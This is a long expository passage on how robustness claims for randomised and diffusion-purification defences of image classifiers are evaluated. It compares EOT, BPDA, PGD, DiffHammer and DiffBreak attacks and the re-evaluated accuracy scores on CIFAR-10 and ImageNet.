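Theory gives a similar result. Sitawarin and colleagues note that, for smooth, convex problems, the error of gradient descent after *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* + *s*/√*T*. Averaging *m* draws at each step replaces *s* with *s*/√*m*, so the second term then depends only on the total number of gradients, *mT*. This is only a rough guide, because a neural network's loss is not convex and PGD uses the signs of the gradient.

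Gao and colleagues tested the idea on five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients. Those attacks had all succeeded on every picture. Gao and colleagues reran them with a single random draw per step instead of averaging.

| Defence | Earlier attack (steps × draws) | Steps with one draw | Success with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 (smaller) | 99.0% |
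| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 (smaller) | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 4,000 (smaller) | 96.1% |

They conclude that the steps of an ordinary attack already average over the noise, and that most of these defences are not random enough to stop it. Against resizing and pruning, the attack needed neither more steps nor smaller ones. Two hundred plain PGD steps on the random model defeated the resizing defence, whose original evaluation had attacked fixed versions of it. That evaluation needed to attack the model the defence actually uses, but it did not need a special method for handling noise.

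The last two rows are less informative about random classifiers. k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer. It is not random, as the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* acknowledges, and the noise in that row came from the attackers, who averaged gradients at randomly shifted copies of the picture. Statistical detection uses noise to test whether a picture has been tampered with, and an attack on it has to pass that test.

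Success rates this close to 100% also cannot show which method is more efficient. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture, gives a better comparison. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model that used noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The model had trained on noisy pictures, which keeps it accurate but, they argue, also weakens the defence. The attacker had a budget of 8/255 and had to make the vote of 500 copies produce one particular wrong label. Using 1,000 gradients in each case, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of the pictures with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

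Averaging helped by 5.5 points against strong noise. Finer tuning might remove some of that gap, because according to the appendix, single-draw attacks did better with small steps and averaged ones with larger steps, and the smallest step tested was half a level. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough.

Taking smaller steps can't replace averaging over draws when the gradient noise is lopsided. Suppose a pixel value's gradient is −1 on nine draws out of ten and +19 on the tenth. The average is +1, so raising the value raises the average loss. But an attack that uses one draw per step will lower the value on about nine steps out of ten, however small the steps are. With enough draws, EOT finds the right direction because the rare large gradient outweighs the others in the average.

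An attacker can also use momentum, which means following a running total of past gradients, with older ones gradually fading, instead of the latest gradient alone. Sitawarin and colleagues combined several such totals with the gap between averaged logits and extra weight on the network's shortcut connections. On Imagenette, their attack reduced the transformation defence's accuracy to 6.3%, whereas standard EOT with the same ten draws per step left it at 70.8%. Momentum alone reduced it to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, with accuracy at 29.9% under their attack and 33.8% under standard EOT.

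On Imagenette, at least 64 of the 70.8 points came from search failure, even though the evaluator had used EOT. The improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

### When the average is a poor guide

EOT searches for a picture that raises the average loss, but such a picture does not always cause errors. In the earlier example of two classifiers and a coin, the average gradient leads to a compromise picture that fools neither classifier, even if the attacker computes that gradient exactly.

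The average gradient can also be zero. Suppose one classifier makes a mistake if a certain pixel rises by five levels, and the other makes a mistake if the same pixel falls by five. If the two losses change at the same rate in opposite directions, their gradients cancel. More draws only bring the estimate closer to zero, so an evaluator using EOT would record 100% accuracy, even though moving the pixel five levels either way would reduce it to 50%. An attacker who targeted just one of the classifiers would have found this weakness.

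EOT also optimises for the average result, which is the wrong objective for an attacker who can submit a picture several times and needs only one error. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the average matters much less in this case, so the best attack would look very different.

Some attacks fail because they stop too soon. AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks designed for deterministic models, usually stops working on a picture as soon as the model mislabels it. A deterministic model will repeat that error, but a random model may have made it by chance on one draw, in which case the attack returns a picture that the classifier usually gets right. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack with ten draws per gradient on their Imagenette defence. It left accuracy at 85.5%, compared with 89.0% without any attack and 6.3% under their own attack. Accuracy was still 77.3% when they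 counted AutoAttack as successful on every picture that produced an error at any point during the run.

### Smoothing the loss around the picture

EOT estimates the gradient at the current picture and gives no information about the loss a short distance away. If the loss has many small bumps and dips, even a perfect estimate of the slope at one point can mislead the attacker. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues found that several defences have a bumpy loss like this, and proposed an attack that follows the slope of a smoothed version.

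They replace the loss at *x* with its average over nearby pictures,

$$\tilde{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x + \eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where η is random noise that the attacker adds to the picture. This operation is a version of the Weierstrass transform, which blurs a function by averaging it with normally distributed weights. Bumps much narrower than σ disappear, while the broader slope remains. If σ is too small, nothing gets smoothed; if it is too large, the nearby pictures are too different to be informative.

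At each step, the attacker samples several nearby pictures, computes gradients at each one under several draws of the defence's noise, and averages all the gradients. If the defence only adds normally distributed noise to its input, averaging over the defence's noise alone (EOT) does much the same thing, because that noise already produces nearby pictures. Sampling nearby pictures as well matters more when the randomness is inside the network.

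Eustratiadis and colleagues tested four defences of that kind on CIFAR-10, using ten-step attacks with a budget of 8/255. The attacks used 16 draws of the defence's noise, 16 nearby pictures, or both. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Defence | Plain PGD | Smoothing only | EOT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
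| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | 72.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 53.3% |

Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. But the combined attack computes 16 × 16 = 256 gradients per step, while each method alone computes 16, so some of the advantage in the last column could come from the extra gradients. They also tried each method alone with 32 samples, and neither matched the combination, but a fair test would give EOT all 256.

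Running PGD for longer also smooths the loss to some extent, because each step computes the gradient at a slightly different point. Without smoothing, increasing the steps from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy from 49.4% to 31.4% for Parametric Noise Injection, from 56.1% to 20.5% for Learn2Perturb and from 39.8% to 13.9% for SE-SNN. All three accuracies are lower than under the ten-step smoothed attack. For Weight-Covariance Alignment, the extra steps reduced accuracy only from 61.7% to 58.6%, but 100 steps with smoothing reduced it to 37.6%, so running PGD for longer did not replace smoothing for this defence.

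A defence can have a rugged loss without being random. Smoothing also reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all under a 100-step attack, from 48.2% to 30.7%. The smoothed attack was still much less successful than the one by Gao and colleagues, which used 40,000 small steps and had a 98.4% success rate against the same type of defence, with the same dataset and budget. The two groups attacked separately trained networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the 30.7% accuracy, too, came from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

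## How far have reported scores fallen under stronger attacks?

Since 2018, researchers have attacked several published defences a second time, and some scores have fallen from over 60% to zero. If the model, the budget and the scoring rule stayed the same, the score fell because the first evaluation missed inputs that fool the model. The second score is still only an upper bound on robustness, because a third attack might lower it again.

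### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed to resist only black-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen.

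The table lists the cases that have both an original score and a later score at the same budget. A budget of 0.031 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to about eight levels out of 255.

| Defence | Data | Budget | Original score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations, some of them random | ImageNet | 0.01 (normalised ℓ₂) | over 60% | 0% |
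| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |

Random resizing and padding enlarges a picture 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible versions. The strongest attack in the original evaluation searched for a picture that would fool the classifier in 21 of them. The designers considered attacking a much larger set but dismissed the idea as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did so with EOT, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The 32.8% covers only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack. Uesato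 and colleagues independently reduced accuracy under the same defence to about 1%.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the activations in each layer to zero and scales up the rest. Its designers tested it only against one gradient step, computed from one draw of the noise. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten draws at each. They also had to fix a numerical fault in the defence, which divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Gao and colleagues later defeated the same type of defence without averaging, so testing with only one step was probably a worse mistake than using only one draw.

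Chance errors cannot explain these results. Athalye and colleagues repeated the count, this time treating an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the final picture ten times out of ten. A picture that the classifier still got right half the time would be mislabelled all ten times in only about one in a thousand tries. Random resizing still scored zero, and activation pruning scored below 10% at the larger budget. Hiding the noise gave these two defences almost no protection, because the same altered picture worked on nearly every draw.

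The input transformations in the second row came from a paper that tested five: cropping and rescaling pictures, reducing their colour depth, compressing them as JPEGs, dropping random pixels and rebuilding the picture from the rest, and replacing small patches with patches from clean pictures (image quilting). The designers could not break the defences with white-box attacks, and they thought this was because the attacker didn't know the random draw. Athalye and colleagues adapted the attack to each transformation. They used EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity function in the backward pass for colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both methods for dropping pixels and quilting. Accuracy with the strongest of the five defences then fell to zero at the smallest budget in the original paper. Quilting might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defence chooses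 its patches, but that is a weaker threat model.

Randomness was central to only three of the seven masking defences. Thermometer encoding, one of the other four, writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, which gives an attacker no usable derivative. Combining it with adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 80%, but the later attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The combined model had trained on adversarial examples from a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

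The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest picture that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence searches imperfectly and often returns a different picture, which spoiled this attack. Their best attack succeeded on 45% of the digits, leaving an accuracy of 55%. The sixth complete success was against an adversarial-example detector that its designers had not intended as a defence.

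The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed during training and adds no noise at test time. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy, in line with its original claim. The claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was modest. Its accuracy was 16% at a perturbation limit where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

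### Random transformations and random ensembles

In 2019, the designers of BaRT, a defence built from random image transformations, reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of earlier defences. Sitawarin and colleagues could not get the original code or weights, so they rebuilt BaRT themselves. Their version's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 25.2% when the attack used better gradients.

One variant of the defence used only transformations with exact derivatives, so it could be attacked with either exact or approximate gradients. Accuracy under attack was 65.3% when the backward pass used the small imitation networks of the original evaluation, and 26.1% when it used exact derivatives. The model, the budget of 16/255 and the 40 attack steps were the same both times, so at least 39 points of the higher score came from bad gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the imitation networks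 failed partly because they had a limited ability to imitate the transformations, and partly because they had trained on untouched pictures but received partly transformed ones during the attack. The transformations also run one after another, so one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

The better-known fall, from 70.8% to 6.3%, happened to a defence that Sitawarin and colleagues built because BaRT's weakness might have come from poorly chosen settings. They tried to make the strongest defence of this kind that they could. They started with 33 transformations and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one, scoring every candidate by its accuracy under their own attack. To save time, the search used shortened training and a weakened attack, so a longer search might have found a better defence. The tuned defence's accuracy fell to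 6.3% under the full attack, which combined a better loss with momentum. That attack came after the test of the rebuilt BaRT, so BaRT's 25.2% is probably too high as well.

On CIFAR-10, the same change of attack lowered the score by only about 4 points, because EOT had already found most of the errors that the stronger attack found. The drop on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the drop on another, even for defences of the same design.

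With random ensembles, which pick one of several trained classifiers for each picture, the earlier attack used the right gradients but for the wrong objective. Dbouk and Shanbhag, who proved that PGD on the averaged loss can miss adversarial examples of such ensembles, built an attack in 2022 that works through the classifiers in turn and keeps a change to the picture only if it makes an error more likely on average. This avoids the compromise picture from the coin example. They concluded that ensembles which had looked more robust than a single adversarially trained network were actually less robust.

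### How diffusion purification works

Most re-evaluations since 2022 have tested diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced a version called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Its diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps and adds a little new noise at each.

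If *x* is the incoming picture and **n** is standard normal noise, the picture that the diffusion model receives is

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;\mathbf{n},$$

where *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the defence adds more noise. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, DiffPure goes a tenth of the way towards pure noise, which is 100 steps out of 1,000. With a standard noise schedule, *a* is then about 0.90, so the picture shrinks to 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. On this scale pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the attacker's eight levels amount to about 0.06. The noise is about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make.

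To support the idea, Nie and colleagues proved that as noise is added to clean and adversarial pictures, the two distributions never move further apart and generally move closer. With enough noise, the diffusion model should barely distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones and should restore both to something natural. But too much noise erases what the picture shows, so the defence has to use an intermediate amount.

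The theorem does not show that the two distributions are close enough at the point where DiffPure stops. The attacker's change is still present in the noisy picture, at 95% of its size. It is hard to see in any one draw, but averaging over many draws recovers it. An attacker who can compute gradients through the defence and average them over the noise may therefore still find a change that survives purification.

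DiffPure can go in front of an existing classifier without retraining, and it seemed to beat adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under attack, against 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data.

### Why the first attack approximated the gradients

Computing an exact gradient normally means storing the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. DiffPure runs a large network up to a hundred times on each picture, and storing all these results takes more memory than a graphics card has. Designers of earlier purification defences had the same problem, so they tested their defences with black-box attacks or with BPDA, which skips the purifier in the backward pass.

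Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which starts from the purified picture and solves a second equation that runs the purification backwards. It computes the gradient along the way, so it never has to store the intermediate pictures. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves such equations in discrete steps, and small errors can make the reconstructed path differ from the one the picture followed. The attack then gets the gradient of a slightly different purification.

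Two methods avoid the backward reconstruction. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so it is short enough to differentiate directly. The attacker uses the surrogate only to compute gradients, and the evaluator tests the resulting picture on the full defence. The other method, gradient checkpointing, saves the picture at certain points and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It gives the gradient of the actual defence but takes longer.

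### From 71% to 46%

Papers quote two figures for DiffPure's original score and two for the 2023 re-evaluation because each was reported for two WideResNet classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the score fell from 70.64% to 46.84% for the smaller classifier, WideResNet-28-10, and from 71.29% to 51.13% for the larger one, WideResNet-70-16. Comparing the original score for one classifier with the re-evaluated score for the other gets the size of the fall wrong.

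Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the attack. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack with 20 draws of the noise per gradient. Lee and Kim used PGD with 200 steps, also with 20 draws per gradient. Their results for the smaller classifier, together with the original score, show the effect of each change separately.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
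| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Replacing the gradients but keeping AutoAttack would have lowered the score by 7 points. Switching to PGD with the old gradients would have raised it by almost 4. Making both changes lowered it by 24. A likely reason is that AutoAttack usually stops at the first error, even one that happens by chance, so it makes little use of better gradients.

The original attack averaged 20 draws, as did the attack that lowered the score to 46.84%, so a lack of averaging can't explain most of this fall.

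In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the larger classifier using checkpointing to compute full gradients, with 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step. They also quote a 2023 evaluation by Chen and colleagues that used full gradients but what they considered too few steps or draws.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Steps × draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 71.29% |
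| Chen and colleagues | full | too few | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate process | 200 × 20 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | full | 200 × 20 | 45.83% |
| Li and colleagues | full | 200 × 40 | 45.64% |
| Li and colleagues | full | 400 × 20 | 46.16% |

Lee and Kim used enough steps and draws but only an approximate gradient, and replacing it with the full gradient lowered the score by a further 5.3 points. Chen and colleagues already used the full gradient, but adding steps and draws lowered the score by 7.7 points. The approximate gradient and the shortage of steps and draws both inflated the score, and fixing only one of them would have left it above 50%. The exact size of each effect is less certain, because different groups ran these attacks and may have used different pictures. Sampling error alone is about 2 points for a test set of 512 pictures, like the one Li and colleagues used,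 but the total fall of 25 points from the original score is far larger.

Doubling the steps or the draws made no real difference. This suggests that Li and colleagues had got what they could out of this kind of attack, though a different kind could still do better. Their attack already took a lot of compute, calling the diffusion model 100 × 20 × 200 = 400,000 times for each picture.

*ADBM* also quotes a score of 81.40% for DiffPure under BPDA, but that figure comes from Nie and colleagues' test of the smaller classifier and doesn't belong in the same series. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also combined exact gradients with PGD and found that DiffPure did worse than its designers had claimed.

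### Conclusions that changed along with the scores

Nie and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure that adds no new noise while it removes the old. With the smaller classifier, it scored 39.86%, about 31 points below the normal version, and they suggested that the extra randomness made the defence more robust. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using their stronger attack and the larger classifier. The version with random denoising scored 45.83%, and one without it scored 41.21%. That gap is less than 5 points, so most of the original 31 probably came from noise that hindered the attack.

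Lee and Kim found something similar with GDMP, another diffusion purifier, which guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the incoming picture. Under BPDA, accuracy was about 75% with or without this guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with the standard guidance, and 6.9% with guidance based on a measure of visual similarity. BPDA was too weak an attack to show that the guidance, which was meant to help, made the defence much weaker. This is presumably because staying close to the incoming picture also preserves the attacker's changes.

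Lee and Kim's tests also reversed the comparison with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network that DiffPure had beaten by 5 points scored 63.4%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its accuracy under attack fell from 69.0% to 58.2%, although Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made such classifiers more robust.

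Some scores changed little under stronger attacks. DiffPure with the smaller classifier had scored 78.58% when the budget limited the straight-line distance to 0.5 instead of limiting each pixel. Under Lee and Kim's attack, it scored 79.45%. That attack ran at full length, although its gradients were still approximate. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and another common classifier, ResNet-50, the score fell from 40.93% to 38.71%. The ImageNet attack ran for 20 steps, a tenth of the number on CIFAR-10, so the small change may reflect the short attack as much as the strength of the defence.

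### DiffHammer and DiffBreak

Later attacks targeted diffusion purification specifically. At a budget of 4/255, *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered one purifier's accuracy to 63.28%, compared with 76.56% under a BPDA attack. It added losses at intermediate denoising steps, which give the attack objectives to optimise before the image reaches the classifier.

Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, argued in 2024 that averaging was the problem. EOT works well if one change to the picture can defeat most draws of the noise. But if different draws need different changes, their gradients can partly cancel, as in the earlier example of two classifiers. DiffHammer therefore alternates between two tasks:

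1. Estimate which of the sampled draws a single change could defeat together.
2. Average the gradients with most of the weight on those draws, and take a step.

To save time, it runs the slow backward pass through the purifier for only one representative draw and applies the result to all the draws.

Wang and colleagues scored each attack by the average accuracy over draws and also by the share of pictures the classifier got right on every one of several draws. The table gives their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, half the budget in the previous tables.

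| Attack | Average accuracy | Correct on every draw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 76.27% | 40.82% |
| PGD with EOT | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

The new attack lowered average accuracy by about 3 points more than PGD with EOT did. The stricter scoring rule made a much bigger difference, lowering DiffPure's score from 66.62% to 35.16% under the same attack. It lowered the score by 14 points even without an attack. Comparing the 35.16% with DiffPure's original score would therefore overstate the attack's effect, because most of the fall comes from the scoring rule.

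Average accuracy fell much further for another purifier in the same tests. This defence adjusts the incoming picture until the diffusion model rates it as more natural. Its average accuracy was 69.57% under BPDA and 40.55% under ordinary PGD with EOT.

Wang and colleagues also tested DiffPure at 8/255, using ten draws for each attacked picture. For 46.3% of the pictures, the attack worked on some draws and failed on others. By contrast, one altered picture had fooled random resizing ten times out of ten. DiffPure's noise may therefore give some protection while it stays hidden, although a better search might find changes that work on more draws. The figures here all come from attacks on hidden noise, and an attacker who knows the draw has an easier task.

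DiffBreak, by Kassis and colleagues, is a toolkit for computing gradients through diffusion purification. They report mistakes in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined, so even some attacks with supposedly exact gradients had used wrong ones. Existing attack software also purified the noisy copies one at a time, which limited the number of draws. DiffBreak purifies them in parallel, using up to 128 draws per gradient on CIFAR-10. With the corrected gradients, AutoAttack succeeded much more often than in previous work, even when a single purification decided each result.

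Kassis and colleagues disagree with the thinking behind *DiffAttack* and *DiffHammer*, which treat the purifier as an obstacle to get around. They argue that because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, an ordinary gradient attack can differentiate through it and steer it into producing a picture that the classifier gets wrong. On this view, extra losses and special weights only distort a gradient that was already correct, and Kassis and colleagues report that these additions made the attacks weaker. Wang and colleagues found that their own method, *DiffHammer*, did better than plain PGD, but Kassis and colleagues say that comparison used faulty gradients. The disagreement therefore depends on whether *DiffHammer* keeps its advantage with the corrected code.

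DiffBreak brought accuracy below 17.19%, but by the stricter scoring rule, so this figure can't follow 71% and 46% in a single series.

Kassis and colleagues got their most dramatic result, an accuracy of about 0%, by changing broad regions of the picture smoothly instead of altering pixels independently. The attack worked even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. It limits changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual limit of 8/255 on each pixel. Under the pixel limit, the defence with majority voting still kept part of its accuracy. The two results are compatible because they concern different threat models.

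### Claims since 2025

Newer defences are now tested against some of the attacks that defeated older ones. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) proposes a purifier that adds different amounts of noise to different parts of a picture, and tests it with BPDA, AutoAttack, and PGD with EOT. It reports that, with the larger WideResNet, the purifier beat earlier methods by 6.12 points under AutoAttack and 3.33 points under PGD with EOT. The second figure is the better guide, because PGD with EOT has been the stronger attack on this type of defence.

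*TARO* (2026) introduces another purifier and includes DiffBreak's smooth attack among its tests. Two standard diffusion purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, scored 0.0% under this attack. These separate experiments support the earlier result, but the test used only 64 pictures, in three trials, so the true accuracy could be as high as about 5%.

*TARO* also reports that its defence withstood pictures computed against DiffPure. Withstanding this kind of transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because pictures made for one purifier may fail against another that has many adversarial examples of its own. The direct attack on *TARO*, with 100 steps and 20 draws per step, is more informative. In both papers the designers attacked their own defence, as DiffPure's designers did in 2022.

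### Which defences get attacked again

The conference study comes closest to an unselected sample, because it included every accepted defence that met its criteria, suspicious-looking or not. Accuracy fell to zero for all three defences that relied on randomness. But even if those three had been a random sample of all noisy defences, three failures out of three would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as low as 37%. They also came from a single year, when few designers attacked their own noisy defences with EOT.

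The other cases were not a sample, because researchers choose targets like these when a successful attack would matter or when something in the original evaluation looks wrong. BaRT attracted attention for a claimed 24-fold improvement, and DiffPure for appearing to beat adversarial training. A second attack that fails to lower the score is also harder to publish, so defences that held up are probably missing from the literature.

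Some of the attackers also had a stake in the outcome. Both Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues, introduced a new purifier in the same paper in which they lowered DiffPure's score, and each group reported that its own purifier did better. Their attacks are still valid, because an altered picture that fools the classifier does so no matter who computed it. But their stake does affect which defences get a thorough second test beyond the one their designers ran.

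The share of re-attacked defences that failed can't be used to estimate the share of all noisy defences that would fail. The true share could be lower if researchers mostly re-attack defences that look weak. It could also be higher, because prominent defences usually get a more careful first evaluation than obscure ones, and most obscure ones have never faced a second attack.

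## How can an evaluator tell whether the attack is failing?

The scores in the previous section fell because somebody built a better attack. Evaluators testing a new defence don't yet have a better attack to compare with their own. When their attack fails on many pictures, they have to find out whether a better one would succeed on them.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that point to masked gradients. An evaluator can check for most of them by comparing two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other. If the attack that should be stronger does worse, it has missed adversarial examples.

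1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Many small steps can reach any picture that one large step can, and the attacker can correct the direction on the way. If the iterative attack does worse, it has probably got stuck where no small step raises the loss.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, and could run the same attack. If ignoring the gradients works better than following them, the gradients are misleading.
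3. An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some pictures. Without a budget, the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so there is always a way to succeed.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. A budget of 8/255 allows every change that 4/255 allows, so success should never become rarer as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should make it much more common.

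Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, up to a budget where accuracy reaches zero. This single curve shows the results of both the larger budget and the unlimited attack. If the iterative attack performs worse than expected, they suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single picture, and trying smaller steps unless the loss improves on most steps.

Random search is a useful check on a gradient attack because it is much weaker. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture affects the loss equally. A perfect gradient step moves all of them in the direction that raises the loss. A random change of the same size moves about half of them the wrong way, so it typically raises or lowers the loss by only 1/√3072, or about 2%, as much as the perfect step raises it. The best of 100,000 random changes achieves about 8%. If that is enough to cause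 an error, a gradient attack that finds no error must be working very badly.

When a classifier adds noise, random search can also wrongly suggest that the gradient attack is failing, because even a very accurate defence will misclassify some of 100,000 points by chance. An evaluator who finds an error this way needs to classify the same point again with fresh noise before concluding that the attack is failing.

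### A defence that showed none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, and Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers on random defences that still used the five signs as a test for masking. Two of the eight introduced Learn2Perturb and Weight-Covariance Alignment, whose scores fell by 12 and 19 points when Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged gradients over the noise and over nearby pictures.

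Popovic and colleagues chose another of the eight as their counterexample. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) proposed adding fresh random noise to a network's weights each time it classifies a picture. In each layer, the noise's standard deviation is α times that of the weights, and training adjusts α along with the weights. Ordinary training shrinks α nearly to zero, so parametric noise injection (PNI) also needs adversarial training, with the noise switched on while the adversarial examples are computed.

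A small CIFAR-10 network with PNI had an accuracy of 45.94% under seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The same network with adversarial training but no noise had 39.14%. Rakin and colleagues asked whether masked gradients could explain the gain, and went through the list:

- A single gradient step left accuracy at 54.48%, so the iterative attack was stronger.
- Transfer attacks left accuracy at about 75%, so the white-box attack was stronger.
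- Accuracy fell as the budget grew and eventually reached 0%, which settled two more signs.
- For random search they reported no experiment. They argued that it matters only when gradient attacks find nothing, whereas PGD could break their defence at larger budgets.

The last argument doesn't work. Even if the attack succeeds at a larger budget, PGD may have missed adversarial examples at 8/255 that random search might have found.

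Rakin and colleagues also increased the number of PGD steps to 100 and found that accuracy stopped falling after about 40 steps. They reasoned that if noisy gradients were protecting the network, enough steps would eventually have broken it. But errors in the gradient average out over many steps only if the steps are small compared with the perturbation budget. When Eustratiadis and colleagues went from 10 steps to 100, the accuracy of a PNI network fell from 49.4% to 31.4%.

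One result in the original paper looked suspicious. With the noise switched off at test time, the PNI network's accuracy under PGD was 31.45%, almost 8 points lower than that of the network trained without noise. Training with noise had apparently not made the weights harder to attack. Rakin and colleagues saw that this raised the question of masking, but relied on the list to answer it. Switching off the noise is not a decisive test either, because the network was never trained to run without it.

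Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, a common larger design, on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked these networks with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, first using one draw per gradient and then using EOT over 25 draws. These are some of their results at a budget of 4/255.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | no noise to average |
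| Noise in the weights, one α per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in the weights, one α per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise in the layer outputs, one α per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

The standard version of PNI (second row) seemed to add almost 10 points of robustness under plain PGD, but under EOT it scored over 6 points lower than the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested five versions at two budgets, and in all ten cases PNI looked better than no noise under PGD and worse under EOT. They found the same reversal in a transformer, a different type of network, although PNI scored only 1 to 2 points lower there under EOT, and the attack averaged over just five draws.

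The size of the 6-point loss is uncertain because the attack on the noisy network computed 25 times as many gradients as the attack on the plain one, and a longer attack would probably lower the plain network's score somewhat too. But the plain network's score would have to fall another 6 points just to match the noisy network's, so no evidence remains for a 10-point gain.

Popovic and colleagues did not repeat all five checks on their ImageNet networks. They relied on Rakin and colleagues' results from CIFAR-10, so the successful attack was on different networks from the ones that passed the checks. This matters less than it might, because a single-step attack was also weaker than PGD on ImageNet, and Eustratiadis and colleagues had already lowered PNI's score on CIFAR-10 by almost 16 points.

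### Why partial masking goes unnoticed

The five signs appear when an attack is so weak that a cruder one does better. PNI weakened PGD, but not that much. If we treat each picture as simply robust or vulnerable, the scores of 60.60% and 44.50% mean that plain PGD found at most 71% of the vulnerable pictures (39.4 out of at least 55.5 in every 100 pictures tested). Such an attack can still improve with more steps and a larger budget, and can still reach 100% success when the budget has no limit.

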